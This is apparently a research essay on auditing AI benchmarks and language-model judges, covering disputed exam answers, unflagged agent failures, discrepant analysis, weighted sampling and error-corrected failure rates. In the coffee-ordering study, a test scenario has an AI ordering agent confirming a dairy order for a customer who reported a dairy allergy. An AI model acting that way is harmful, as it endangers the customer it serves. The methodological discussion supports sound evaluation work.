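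A question went into the uncertain group for any of four reasons: the answer depended on a non-standard assumption, it required an authoritative outside source, experts still disagreed, or nobody on the project had the right knowledge. The last reason differs from the others because a question about, say, an obscure inscription may have a good answer that a specialist could confirm in minutes. The team therefore labelled each uncertain question with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it, which makes it possible to send the questions to suitable reviewers.

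How often reviewers were uncertain varied widely by subject. Among questions that were not verified as published, they called at least 92% of those in mathematics and in biology or medicine well posed. In physics, engineering, the humanities and a miscellaneous category, they could not decide on about two thirds to three quarters. Those four subject groups make up 31% of the exam, or about 775 questions. If few of these were verified as published, they account for about 520 to 600 of the 689 uncertain questions.

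The team limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it expected it could check the results. That limit helps explain the unsettled questions in engineering and the humanities, but not those in physics.

### A disputed answer about speculative decoding

Even among the revised questions, some corrections are open to argument. One concerns speculative decoding, a method for making language models write faster. A small "draft" model proposes the next few words, and the large "target" model checks them all at once. The target accepts a proposed word with probability

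min(1, P_target / P_draft)

where the two P's are the probabilities that the target and the draft give to that word. The question describes a sanity check in which the same model plays both roles, and asks for the expected acceptance rate.

The reference answer was "less than 1". According to the original solution, graphics chips use different routines for generating one word at a time and for checking several together. The routines round differently, so the same model can give slightly different probabilities for the same word.

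The Alibaba team objected that identical models give identical probabilities, so the ratio is always 1 and the target accepts every word. The team changed the answer to "exactly 1" and classified the original as an error that confused the algorithm with the hardware.

The team's procedure had no step for the question's author to reply, but the original solution suggests a good reply. The acceptance rate, averaged over the draft's proposals, is the smaller of the draft's and the target's probabilities for each possible word, added up over all words. Suppose there are only two possible words, and the draft gives them probabilities of 0.600 and 0.400, while rounding makes the target give 0.599 and 0.401. The acceptance rate is then 0.599 + 0.400, or 0.999. Any difference in rounding that changes the probabilities brings the rate below 1.

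Both answers are therefore correct, one for the algorithm on paper and the other for a program running on real hardware. "Exactly 1" is the more natural answer to a question about expected acceptance rates, but a programmer who insisted on it when running a sanity check on real hardware might waste a day looking for a nonexistent bug. Adding "assuming exact arithmetic" to the question would settle the dispute. Because only the answer was changed, a model that accounts for rounding now loses marks, where previously a model that reasoned from the formula did.

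### Scores on the corrected questions

The Alibaba team scored models on the text-only questions, about 86% of the exam, before and after the revision. It also reported separate scores for questions whose wording or answer had changed, but not for the verified or uncertain questions. The last column below gives estimated scores for all unchanged questions.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised | Unchanged questions (estimate) |
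|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

The estimate works because unchanged questions should contribute nothing to the gain. For each of these five models, the gain on the whole exam is 26% of the gain on the changed questions, so the changed questions must be about 26% of the total, or some 560. (The table omits DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose gains differ by 0.7 points between the paper's text and its results table. For the models shown, the difference is at most 0.2.)

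That 26% is also a better estimate of the error rate than the 45.7% in the revised group, because many revisions corrected only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. It is still well above the makers' 15.4%, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because some of the changes only repaired notation.

After correction, every model did better on the changed questions than on the rest, by 1 point for Gemini and 19 for Grok. The entry test probably explains part of this, because it admitted sound questions only if they were hard but could admit easy ones whose reference answers were wrong. Using models in the review may have favoured corrections that agreed with them. The unchanged questions also include the uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong reference answers.

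Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, so it had an interest in the results. But Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 34 points on the changed questions, which is in the middle of the range for the models tested.

Correction moved GPT-5.2 from third to first among the five models on these questions and cut Gemini's lead over it on the whole exam from 7 points to 5.

### Reporting a large uncertain group

The same 26% ratio suggests that the revised scores for the whole exam still include the uncertain questions with their original answers. Although the team separated these questions in the data, a reader who sees only Gemini's 48.2% score can't tell how much of it depends on them.

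Suppose two models each answer 900 of the 1,811 verified and revised questions correctly. On the 689 uncertain questions, Model A matches 250 of the reference answers and Model B matches 120.

| Treatment of the uncertain questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original answers | 46.0% | 40.8% |
| Drop them | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Count them all as failures | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Count them all as passes | 63.6% | 63.6% |

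Keeping the original answers gives Model A a 5-point lead that comes entirely from answers nobody could verify. Model A may know more about the humanities, or it may have seen the published answers during training. Dropping the uncertain questions removes the lead but also changes what the exam tests. If about 560 of them come from physics, engineering, the humanities and the miscellaneous category, dropping them reduces those subjects from 31% of the exam to about 12%.

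A range reflects the uncertainty, but 36.0% to 63.6% is wider than the gap between the best and worst models in the Alibaba team's results. Reporting separate scores for settled and uncertain questions would be more useful. Models A and B both passed 49.7% of the settled questions, but Model A matched 36% of the uncertain reference answers and Model B matched 17%. The second score should be called agreement with the reference answer, since nobody knows whether a match is correct.

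The makers plan to respond to such criticism with HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version of the exam. If they publish each question's status with its answer, developers can recalculate both scores as specialists settle the remaining disputes.

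## Failures that no judge flagged

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated conversations of five to nine customer messages, and an automated gate passed or failed each conversation. The gate reported no failures in a batch of 100 conversations, but a person who read the same transcripts and the agent's actions found 23 distinct defects.

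Reviewing flags would have changed nothing here, because there were none. Such a review can only remove failures from the count, so the failure rate can rise only if someone also reads the cases that passed and finds failures among them.

The 23 defects show that the gate's 0% was wrong, but they do not mean that 23% of the conversations failed, since one conversation can contain several defects and one defect can recur.

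### Defects in the notes but not in the verdict

The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. A language-model judge separately scored how well the agent understood the customer's intent, matched the brand's voice and personalised the service. The judge could also note suspected bugs. The gate did not use the scores or the notes, so the result of 0 out of 23 barely measures the judge's ability to recognise defects.

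In another set of 220 conversations, all of which passed, the judge wrote notes about 125. According to a keyword search, 114 of the notes described a problem with the cart or with confirming the order. The scoring rubric had no category for either problem, and the judge scored 113 of the 114 under "brand voice".

In one scenario, a customer with dairy items in the cart mentions a dairy allergy, then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge has to compare the allergy with the cart to decide whether the agent responded safely, but this case was also categorized as "brand voice". The reviews confirmed 30 recurring defect patterns across three batches. Of these, 15 concerned order tracking, guardrails, safety or error recovery, none of which had its own category.

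Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate. This would probably catch more defects but could produce many false flags. Two annotators who labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output found defects in 15 and 9, with 8 in common. Together they found 16 defective conversations (20%), while the judge had written notes about 57% of its set. If the two sets are comparable, either the annotators missed most of the defects or about two thirds of the notes were wrong. The paper reports no human check of the notes.

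The overlap between the annotators gives a rough estimate of how many defects both missed. If they missed defects independently, the expected total is 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 defective conversations, so both overlooked about one. But people tend to overlook the same subtle defects, so 17 is more likely to be too low than too high.

The paper's title refers to a different result. The paper reports that the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring patterns (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%) in what it treats as an earlier batch. The numbering suggests that this batch was the first 31 of the same 100 conversations, all of which the gate passed, so the two catches probably came from the judge's log of low scores rather than the gate.

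Searching through passed cases produces false alarms too. In a third batch, reviewers reported 147 suspected problems. A second check, designed to refute them, confirmed 85 and rejected 22.

### Retesting only the disagreements

Medical researchers met the same problem when new DNA tests for chlamydia appeared to detect infections that the older reference tests missed. They used a method called discrepant analysis, in which a third test settled cases where the new test and the reference disagreed, and both were assumed to be right where they agreed. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that this method makes a new test look better than it is, even when the third test is perfect.

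An invented example in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) shows the size of the bias. It has 3,000 specimens, and the last column gives the number from people who really have the condition.

| New test | Reference test | Specimens | Condition present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 1,710 |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 240 |
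| Negative | Positive | 200 | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 60 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The estimates of both for the new test depend on which specimens the researchers recheck.

| Specimens rechecked with a perfect test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the reference test decides | 90.0% | 40.0% |
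| The 800 disagreements | 98.6% | 61.3% |
| All 3,000 | 95.6% | 53.1% |

The new test missed 90 people with the condition. Rechecking only the cases where the new test and the reference test disagree finds just 30 of them, because the reference test missed the other 60 too. The recheck also misses 90 false positives that both tests share, so these still count as correct detections.

An AI audit has the same structure if it rechecks only answers that differ from a reference answer. When the system and the reference contain the same mistake, their answers match and nobody checks them. The SQL experts who also read accepted answers found most of the errors in those answers.

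Hadgu's criticism started a debate. Chernesky, Sellors and Mahony (1998) replied by letter to a longer paper Hadgu published in 1997. Researchers also argued over whether discrepant analysis was still better than trusting a faulty reference test, which is biased too. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (1998) examined that question for cases where the new test may be more sensitive than the reference.

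The example above gives the defenders some support, because rechecking the disagreements leaves the sensitivity 3 points too high, while trusting the reference leaves it almost 6 points too low. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that either method can be closer to the truth. With a perfect third test, however, the error in discrepant analysis always favours the new test, and a developer's audit of its own product needs protection against that kind of error.

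*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 systematic review, says that experts typically advise against the method, but some researchers still use it. For example, *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting*, a chlamydia study in Fiji, did no further testing when its two tests agreed. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) took a better approach. It investigated the disagreements and reported the findings, but did not use them to recalculate the test's performance. AI evaluators could likewise publish the explanations for their flags next to an unchanged raw rate.

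### Why reviewed cases are misleading

A related error is to calculate a test's accuracy from only the patients whose condition was verified. Doctors usually verify positive results more often than negative ones, so the verified patients are not typical of everyone tested. *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) warns that omitting the unverified cases can seriously bias the results, a problem now known as verification bias. Discrepant analysis instead keeps the unverified cases and assumes their test results are correct.

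Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 outputs. A reviewer reads all 50 flagged outputs and confirms 40 as failures, then reads 50 random passes and finds 2 failures. Among the 100 reviewed outputs, the judge caught 40 of 42 failures, an apparent sensitivity of 95%. But at a rate of 2 failures per 50 passes, all 950 passes would contain about 38 failures. The judge therefore probably caught only 40 of about 78 failures, or 51%.

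The failure rate is also easy to get wrong. It is 4.0% if the evaluator counts only confirmed flags, 42% among the reviewed outputs, and 7.8% after allowing for failures among the unread passes. The last figure is imprecise because it relies on a sample of only 50 passes. The 95% interval for 2 failures in 50 is about 1% to 13%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 5% to 17%.

Begg and Greenes point out that any correction depends on assumptions about how researchers chose the cases to verify. In this example, the 50 passes have to be a random sample. If the reviewer picked passes that looked suspicious, applying their failure rate to all the passes would overestimate the number of missed failures.

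### Weighting each group by its size

The remedy is to sample every group, including the cases that passed, and to weight each group's failure rate by the group's share of all cases:

overall rate = sum over groups of (group size / all cases) × (failures found / cases reviewed)

Reviewers can read a larger share of the items in groups that contain more failures, because the weights correct for the uneven sampling. In the medical example, Hawkins and colleagues recheck 200 specimens from each of the four groups. With these 800 tests, they estimate the sensitivity to within 1.4 percentage points. Without the grouping, the same precision would take about 1,450 tests.

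In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) applied such weights to 46,479 AI translations of passages in Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. Metzger ranked the translations by predicted risk, without using a human translation, and drew 500 from each of six groups. A panel of three models then checked these against a human translation.

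| Predicted risk | Translations | Major errors among the 500 checked | Estimated major errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 500 riskiest | 500 | 28.0% | 140 |
| Rest of the top fifth | 8,796 | 4.6% | 405 |
| Second fifth | 9,296 | 3.4% | 316 |
| Third fifth | 9,296 | 1.4% | 130 |
| Fourth fifth | 9,296 | 2.2% | 205 |
| Lowest fifth | 9,295 | 1.8% | 167 |

The panel found major errors in 6.9% of the 3,000 translations it checked, but the weighted estimate for all the translations is 2.9%, or about 1,363 errors. An auditor who read only the 500 translations in the riskiest group would find errors in more than a quarter of them but miss 90% of the estimated total.

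Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, then labelled 500 translations, most of them chosen to include difficult cases. The panel had flagged 185 of the 190 that Metzger considered wrong (97.4%). It had also flagged 102 that Metzger accepted, so only 64.5% of its flags were correct. The panel had called the error minor in all but 6 of those 102 cases.

The panel would probably catch less than 97.4% of errors in ordinary translations, because errors were unusually common in this sample. It missed 5 errors among the 213 translations it passed, or 2.3%. In the full collection, the panel would flag about 12% of translations and pass the other 88%. If its flags and passes were wrong as often there as in the sample, 7.9% of all translations would be errors it caught and 2.1% would be errors it missed, so it would catch 79% of errors. A small error rate among passed translations matters much more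 when most translations pass. The real figure may differ from 79%, because translations chosen for their difficulty are a poor guide to the rest.

### The unread pairs in the deduplication study

The deduplication study reported 17 failures in its first corpus after the audit. Schelpe also read 140 disputed pairs that the panel had not flagged and found 3 wrong answers, which the failure count does not include.

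Another 51 disputed pairs went unread. If they had the same mix of verdicts as the others, about 184 disputed pairs were unflagged in total. At a rate of 3 in 140, about 4 of these answers were wrong, which raises the count from 17 to 21. (The 95% interval for 3 in 140 is 0.7% to 6.1%, so the 4 could be anything from 1 to 11.)

The largest group is the 1,388 pairs on which the judges did not disagree. The study's check of disputed pairs did not cover them, and a 1% failure rate among them would add about 14 failures to the 17 that Schelpe reported. The table also includes the 4 failures from the disputed pairs.

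| Assumed failure rate in the 1,388 pairs | Failures added | Total failures | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 21 | 1.3% |
| 0.5% | 7 | 28 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 14 | 35 | 2.2% |
| 2.1%, as in the disputed pairs | 30 | 51 | 3.2% |

The audit lowered the failure rate from 2.6% to 1.1%. A 1% failure rate in the undisputed pairs would cancel most of that reduction, and a 2.1% rate would more than cancel it.

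Deduplication might not have caused some of these added failures, because the baseline may have made the same mistakes. A review of the undisputed pairs would have to compare the two answers to find out. Judges may also be right more often when they all call a pair equivalent than when they disagree, which would make the last row pessimistic.

The result could still change which models pass. Gemini and Llama had six failures each on this corpus, and six more would put either model over the 5% limit. If one of those additional failures came from the disputed pairs, the other five would have to come from the model's roughly 350 undisputed pairs, a failure rate of 1.4%. If the rate is similar for all four models, a reviewer who read about 215 random undisputed pairs and found no failures could be 95% confident that it was below 1.4%. Schelpe had already read 161 disputed pairs, so this would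 have been a reasonable amount of work.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

Evaluators who know how often a judge errs can correct its failure rate without having people review every new batch. The oldest method is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs it passes. The formula subtracts the expected false flags, then scales up the rest to allow for missed failures. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the judge's sensitivity is 51.3% and its specificity is 98.9% (it passed 912 of 922 acceptable outputs). A flag rate of 5% therefore gives a true rate of 7.8%, the same as the weighted estimate. If the judge flags 7% of the next batch, the estimate becomes 11.8%, provided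 its sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

That proviso is hard to check, and when failures are rare, a small error in specificity can change the corrected failure rate a lot. The panel in the deduplication study flagged 2.9% of pairs on the second corpus. If its sensitivity was 80%, the corrected failure rate is 1.1% with a specificity of 98%, but slightly below zero with a specificity of 97%. On 200 acceptable pairs, those specificities differ by two false flags.

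The correction also fails for a gate that flags nothing, because the formula then gives a true rate of zero or less, however many defects people find. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a gate had a 10% flag rate and a sensitivity of about 20%, the true rate would be 29% to 56%, depending on the gate's specificity. They call this an illustration because they did not measure specificity, and because their sensitivity is a share of defect patterns while the flag rate is a share of conversations.

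Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids both problems. A person labels a random sample of the outputs, and the evaluator corrects the judge's flag rate by the average difference between the two:

true rate = flag rate on all outputs + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) in the sample

Suppose the judge flags 50 of 1,000 outputs and a person labels a random sample of 200. The judge flagged 10 of the 200, 2 of them wrongly, and missed 8 failures among the other 190. Subtracting the false flags from the missed failures gives a correction of (8 − 2) / 200, or 3 percentage points, which raises the estimated failure rate from 5% to 8%.

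The human labels alone would also give 8%, since the person found 16 failures in 200. Adding the judge's verdicts on the other 800 outputs reduces the standard error by nearly a fifth in this example, and a better judge would reduce it further. The method still works if a gate flags nothing, because the estimate is then the failure rate in the human sample.

Recent papers adapt these methods to language-model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the Rogan-Gladen formula but does not treat the judge's sensitivity and specificity as known. Its confidence interval accounts for uncertainty from the limited number of test items and the limited number of human labels used to measure the judge's errors. The paper also gives a procedure for dividing the human labelling between correct and incorrect outputs.

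Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the two approaches and derive conditions under which prediction-powered estimates are more precise. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses Schelpe's question of whether a failure rate is below a fixed limit. It adjusts the passing threshold for errors in measuring the judge, to control the risk of wrongly passing a system.

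None of these methods corrects errors in the human labels. If the person who labels the sample is too lenient, the corrected rate will be too low, and the confidence interval will not reflect that error.

### Missed problems in code review

The delivery company DoorDash uses an AI system to comment on programmers' code changes. The easiest way to evaluate such a system is to count how many of its comments programmers accept, but that count leaves out bugs the system didn't mention. DoorDash therefore built DashBench, which replays past code changes through several review systems and counts each real problem that a system misses as a failure.

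The main report covers 105 code changes. DoorDash combined the findings of the systems under test, removed the false ones, and grouped duplicates, which left 832 distinct problems. In its scores, it weights a critical problem eight times as heavily as a low-severity one.

| System | Weighted share of comments that were real | Weighted share of problems found | Critical problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
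| DoorDash's production reviewer | 87.0% | 53.6% | 25 of 40 |
| GPT 5.5 reviewing in a single pass | 84.1% | 30.7% | 15 of 40 |

The production reviewer found far more of the problems than GPT 5.5 did, but a company that looked only at whether comments were correct would consider the two systems nearly equal. The production reviewer still missed 15 critical problems, and its advantage comes mostly from medium- and low-severity ones. The two systems found almost the same share of critical and high-severity problems combined (52.8% and 51.7%), because GPT 5.5 found more of the high-severity ones.

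These shares are probably too high, because the 832 problems don't include any that every system missed. Adding a new system to the comparison can reveal more problems and lower the scores of the old ones. Rerunning the same system can have the same effect, because its comments vary between runs.

DashBench partly addresses this by including code changes whose problems became evident after release, when programmers reversed or urgently fixed them. It also includes nearly faultless changes, to test whether a system flags nothing when there is little to report. DoorDash chose all 105 cases from about 1,000 candidates to test different kinds of review, so the results do not show how often its reviewer misses problems in everyday work.

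DoorDash also found that human labels were often wrong, even when the labeller had written the code. Programmers overlooked real problems and accepted weak comments. The company's reviewers re-examined the evidence by hand where the programmers' labels, the original findings and an AI judge disagreed. Checking only disagreements has the same weakness as discrepant analysis, because a mistake shared by all three sources would remain in the benchmark.

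## How the audits differ in design and effect

The audits described so far differ in almost every choice an auditor makes. The last column of the table gives failure rates unless otherwise noted, and a dash means unknown.

| Audit | What people reviewed | Selection | Reviewers | Blinding | Rules fixed | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication, second corpus (Schelpe) | 19 pairs of answers | Panel's flags | The author, whose company sells the tool | None mentioned | Probably after the results | 2.9% to 0.75% |
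| Planted claims (Selvam and Ghosh) | 88 verdicts | Shuffled queue of passes and flags | One person | – | – | Apparent false flags: 209 of 1,348; definite ones on review: 0 of 25 |
| Production SQL judge (Liu, Wu and Fang) | 234 queries | Mostly flagged | Two authors, then an outsider | Outsider saw no earlier verdicts | – | 78.6% to 17.9% of this set |
| SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI) | 138 tasks | Tasks that o3 did not solve reliably | At least six engineers per task | – | – | 20.0% to 11.7% for a model with 400 passes, 31 of them on defective tasks |
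| SWE-Bench Pro (OpenAI) | 286 tasks | Automated filter | Five engineers per task | Formed a view before seeing the AI analysis | – | No corrected score; 27% to 34% of tasks broken |
| SQL answers (Liu, Qiao and colleagues) | 1,028 answers | All answers by two models in one run | Two SQL experts | Saw no references or test results | In advance, but for another question | 9.9% to 20.0% and 9.8% to 17.2% |
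| MedCalc-Bench (Ye and colleagues) | 50 items | Old and new answers differed | Three physicians, one per item | Saw neither answer | – | 31–38%, then 16 to 23 points lower |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Zhai and colleagues) | 2,500 questions | Whole exam | Outside specialists and Alibaba staff | Saw the reference answers | – | 59.6% to 51.8% for Gemini 3 Pro |
| Coffee orders (Zhang and colleagues) | 100 conversations | Whole batch, all passed | One person | – | – | No failures, then 23 distinct defects |

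The failure rate rose in only two rows, the SQL answers and the coffee orders. In both, people read outputs that had passed.

### Choosing what to review

Most of these audits used failures or disagreements to decide what people should read. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) instead treat a question as suspicious if success on it is not positively correlated with success on the rest of the test.

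Their method starts from the usual practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that score captures everything the benchmark measures about a model, the chance of a right answer follows the Rasch model from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If more able models do better on every question, the correlation between any two questions should never be negative. The team averages each question's correlations with all the others and sends the 50 questions with the lowest averages to an expert.

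The team tried this on nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. Reviewers included two licensed medical professionals and a native Thai speaker. On the benchmark where the method worked best, they confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50 questions (84%). One question asked for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, and the grading script accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". Another asked for a story about a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" is British slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about an actual bird scored better.

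A precision of 84% is less impressive if flaws are common anyway. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, people found about 30 of the first 100 questions invalid, nearly all because the script rejected correct answers. A screen on that benchmark therefore needs a precision above 30% to do better than picking questions at random. The other benchmarks have no such baseline because the experts read only flagged questions, without a random control group like the one in the SQL study. The method also needs results from many different models, and the team recommends 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. A public leaderboard may have that many, but a single developer may not.

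Correlations don't help with a question that every model fails, because the results don't vary. Guo (2026) shows in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that such cases deserve attention, using 50,000 test images from ImageNet, a standard image collection that two teams have relabelled by hand. According to the more recent relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong.

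Reviewing only those images would be efficient, but it would cover about a fifth of the wrong labels (61% × 3.8% / 11.1%), because the images make up 3.8% of the collection. Builders of hard benchmarks often keep only the items that models fail, and so they collect wrong labels, as happened with the entry test for Humanity's Last Exam.

BenchGuard, which Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, needs no test results, so developers can run it before releasing a benchmark. A language model reads a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software setup together and reports where they conflict. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, it found 12 defects that the benchmark's makers later confirmed, although nine subject experts had helped review the tasks. One task required molecules in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures,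 but the grading script looked for drug names such as "Foscarnet".

The team also tested BenchGuard on 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had already corrected 24 separate problems. Five models together identified 20 of them, and the best single model identified 13. The whole run cost less than $15.

Of the models' 383 findings, including duplicates, 272 matched none of the experts' corrections. The team sorted these in under an hour and found five groups of probable further defects. In one, the reference solution silently dropped two samples, an error that all five models flagged and the experts had not corrected. The experts' corrections were not a complete list of defects, so the results show that BenchGuard finds many real problems but not what share of its findings are right.

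### What the reviewer sees first

Truong and colleagues suggest saving experts' time by having a language model assess each question first, so experts only have to check its reasoning. But a reviewer who has just read a confident verdict may be inclined to accept it, an effect called anchoring.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this risk in its own audit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had assessed whether judges' written explanations supported their decisions, and one annotator checked 120 of these assessments with Claude's verdicts in view. The two agreed on 110 (kappa 0.83), which the paper calls an upper bound because the annotator was not blinded. In all ten disagreements, Claude had rejected an explanation that the annotator accepted. The annotator therefore did not simply copy Claude, but the size of any anchoring effect is unknown because nobody repeated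 the task without the verdicts.

The paper cites GPT-4o's lower agreement with the same annotator, on 103 of the 120 explanations, as a reason to prefer Claude. Anchoring may explain part of the gap, because the annotator had seen Claude's verdicts but apparently not GPT-4o's. Hiding Claude's verdicts on a random half of the cases would have measured this effect without adding to the annotator's work.

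Guo had an annotator label images without seeing any model's output. The annotator reached a decision on 140 images from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard for classifiers, and judged 14 of the dataset's labels wrong. Only one of those 14 was flagged by both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, so a reviewer who checked only the labels that both models flagged would have missed the other 13.

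Guo also tested the annotator on images whose correct labels were already known. The annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels and rejected no correct ones. Correcting for those misses raises the estimated error rate in ImageNet-A from 10% to 14%. The interval is wide (7% to 25%), but a few control items let an auditor estimate how many errors a careful reviewer misses.

### What a small recheck can prove

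Auditors often have someone repeat part of the review, but a perfect match may prove little, as Kwon (2026) explains in *We Fixed the Scorer First*. The study tested an AI system that reviews code. A language model judged whether each of the system's claims about the code was real, and in one configuration the model found no false claims among 178. A recheck of 40 verdicts from the study matched every one.

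A sample with no disagreements only sets an upper limit on the disagreement rate, as with the 25 flags in the planted-claims review. For the 40 verdicts in the recheck, that limit is about 7%, which is well above the 0% to 1.1% error rates the recheck was meant to support. Ruling out a disagreement rate above 0.5% would take about 600 verdicts with no disagreements.

The rechecker was also a model, so Kwon describes the result as agreement between models, not verification. Half of the 40 verdicts came from Kwon's own system, and all of those were on claims the scorer had accepted. The recheck therefore could not show whether the scorer had wrongly rejected any of that system's claims.

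Kwon learned more from a smaller test with known answers. It contained 12 genuine claims and 12 that Kwon had made false, for example by reversing their meaning. The scorer rejected all 12 false claims, accepted 11 genuine ones and abstained on the other. This is direct evidence that the scorer can tell true claims from false ones, but the result is also compatible with a scorer that misses up to about 22% of false claims. Six of the false claims also said the code was correct, so the scorer could have rejected them without reading the code.

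### Errors in the audit itself

Even a careful reviewer can't make up for faulty audit software. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded the bugs in their own audit of five safety benchmarks. The audit made small edits to questions and checked whether models' scores changed only when they should. They found five kinds of error, all of which can produce plausible results.

| Error | What happened | How it could mislead a reader |
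|---|---|---|
| Edits that never reach the model | The scoring code ignored the new answer labels, so edited and original prompts were identical | The model seems unaffected by the edit |
| Faulty extraction of answers | A text search found an answer in only 44% of one model's responses and counted the rest as wrong | The score partly measures the text search |
| Wrong scoring | The code treated the stereotyped sentence in each pair as correct | A score of 99% looks like excellent fairness but means strong stereotyping |
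| Broken pairing | The software resampled original and edited questions separately | The error bars are wrong |
| Misread metric | The metric rewarded a change in answers where a fair model should not change | A fair model makes the benchmark look broken |

The team introduced one bug while fixing another. Its new scorer for ToxiGen, a test for recognising hate speech, compared the probabilities of two label words but requested only the 50 most likely next words. Usually neither label was among them, so the scorer defaulted to the more common class. As a result, changes in format or wording appeared to have exactly zero effect. The team found the bug only when it inspected the raw probabilities.

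None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six of the team's checks, but none could have, because two of the checks were still only proposals. The result is therefore not evidence about the benchmarks. *Auditing the Audit* is a case study of two models, so it also can't show how common such errors are elsewhere. Its most useful proposal is that auditors publish a log of every error, recording how they found it, whether a repair had introduced it, what the wrong number looked like and how much the correction changed that number. A log like this might have explained why the deduplication study gives both 643 and 800 as its number of complete pairs.

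Hand scoring can also introduce errors that go unnoticed at first. Kwon first scored the code reviews by hand, but later found that six claims had been credited to four runs with empty output, and then rebuilt the scoring method and remeasured everything. Kwon also does not claim preregistration for the part of the study that scored a competing tool. The last timestamp on the scoring rules for that tool is four minutes after scoring started, when seven of the eight batches were already done, and the earlier versions are lost.

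A further check found that the study's main positive result was not statistically significant. One configuration found the planted bug in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14, a significant difference if the runs are independent (p = 0.017). But the 24 runs were three attempts at each of eight files, and comparing the configurations by file raises p to 0.0625.

The order of steps can also hide errors, for instance if auditors remove defective items before calculating how many there were. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this for a benchmark of search tasks. People checked a sample of items that had passed the automated filters, and the team used their verdicts to estimate the defect rate in the whole pool before discarding the items that most reviewers had called defective.

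Discarding the defective items found in a random check cleans only the sample. In a pool of 500 items, a check of 100 might find 5 defective ones. The 400 unchecked items probably contain about 20 more, so removing the 5 would leave a released benchmark of 495 items with a defect rate of about 4%.

### When removing items changes the result

The effect of removing items on a score depends on two quantities:

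change in rate = share of items removed × (rate on kept items − rate on removed items)

The audit in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* had a small effect. The paper's benchmark tests judges on 2,092 pairs of answers, one correct and one with a planted error. The team marked 431 pairs (20.6%) as low quality because the error was too easy to spot. Leaving them out changed no result for any of the seven judges by more than 2.4 points. The largest change was on a measure covering all the pairs, so that judge's scores on the kept and removed pairs differed by only about 12 points.

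One of the paper's authors checked all 431 of these pairs and confirmed that the planted error was present and correctly labelled, so they were not defective items. Most judges also scored above 90% on most measures, which left little room for easy pairs to differ from the rest. The result therefore doesn't show that removing defective items is harmless.

In the SWE-bench Verified example, the evaluator removes a smaller share of items, but the failure rate falls by 8.3 points because the model's failure rate is 50 points higher on defective tasks than on sound ones.

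Guo reports far more defects in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of 10,980 images that one model could not classify in any of 324 crops. About half the images come from ImageNet, and 32% of those have no correct label among the accepted answers. In the other half, which includes sketches and photographs from other collections, one annotator found wrong labels on 41% of 143 images. Guo estimates that 36% to 44% of the whole benchmark is mislabelled.

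The effect of correcting the ImageNet half depends on what happens to the old labels.

| Scoring rule | Best model before | Best model after |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: accept the original label or any class that annotators found in the image | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Strict: accept only classes that annotators found | 64.3% | 65.3% |

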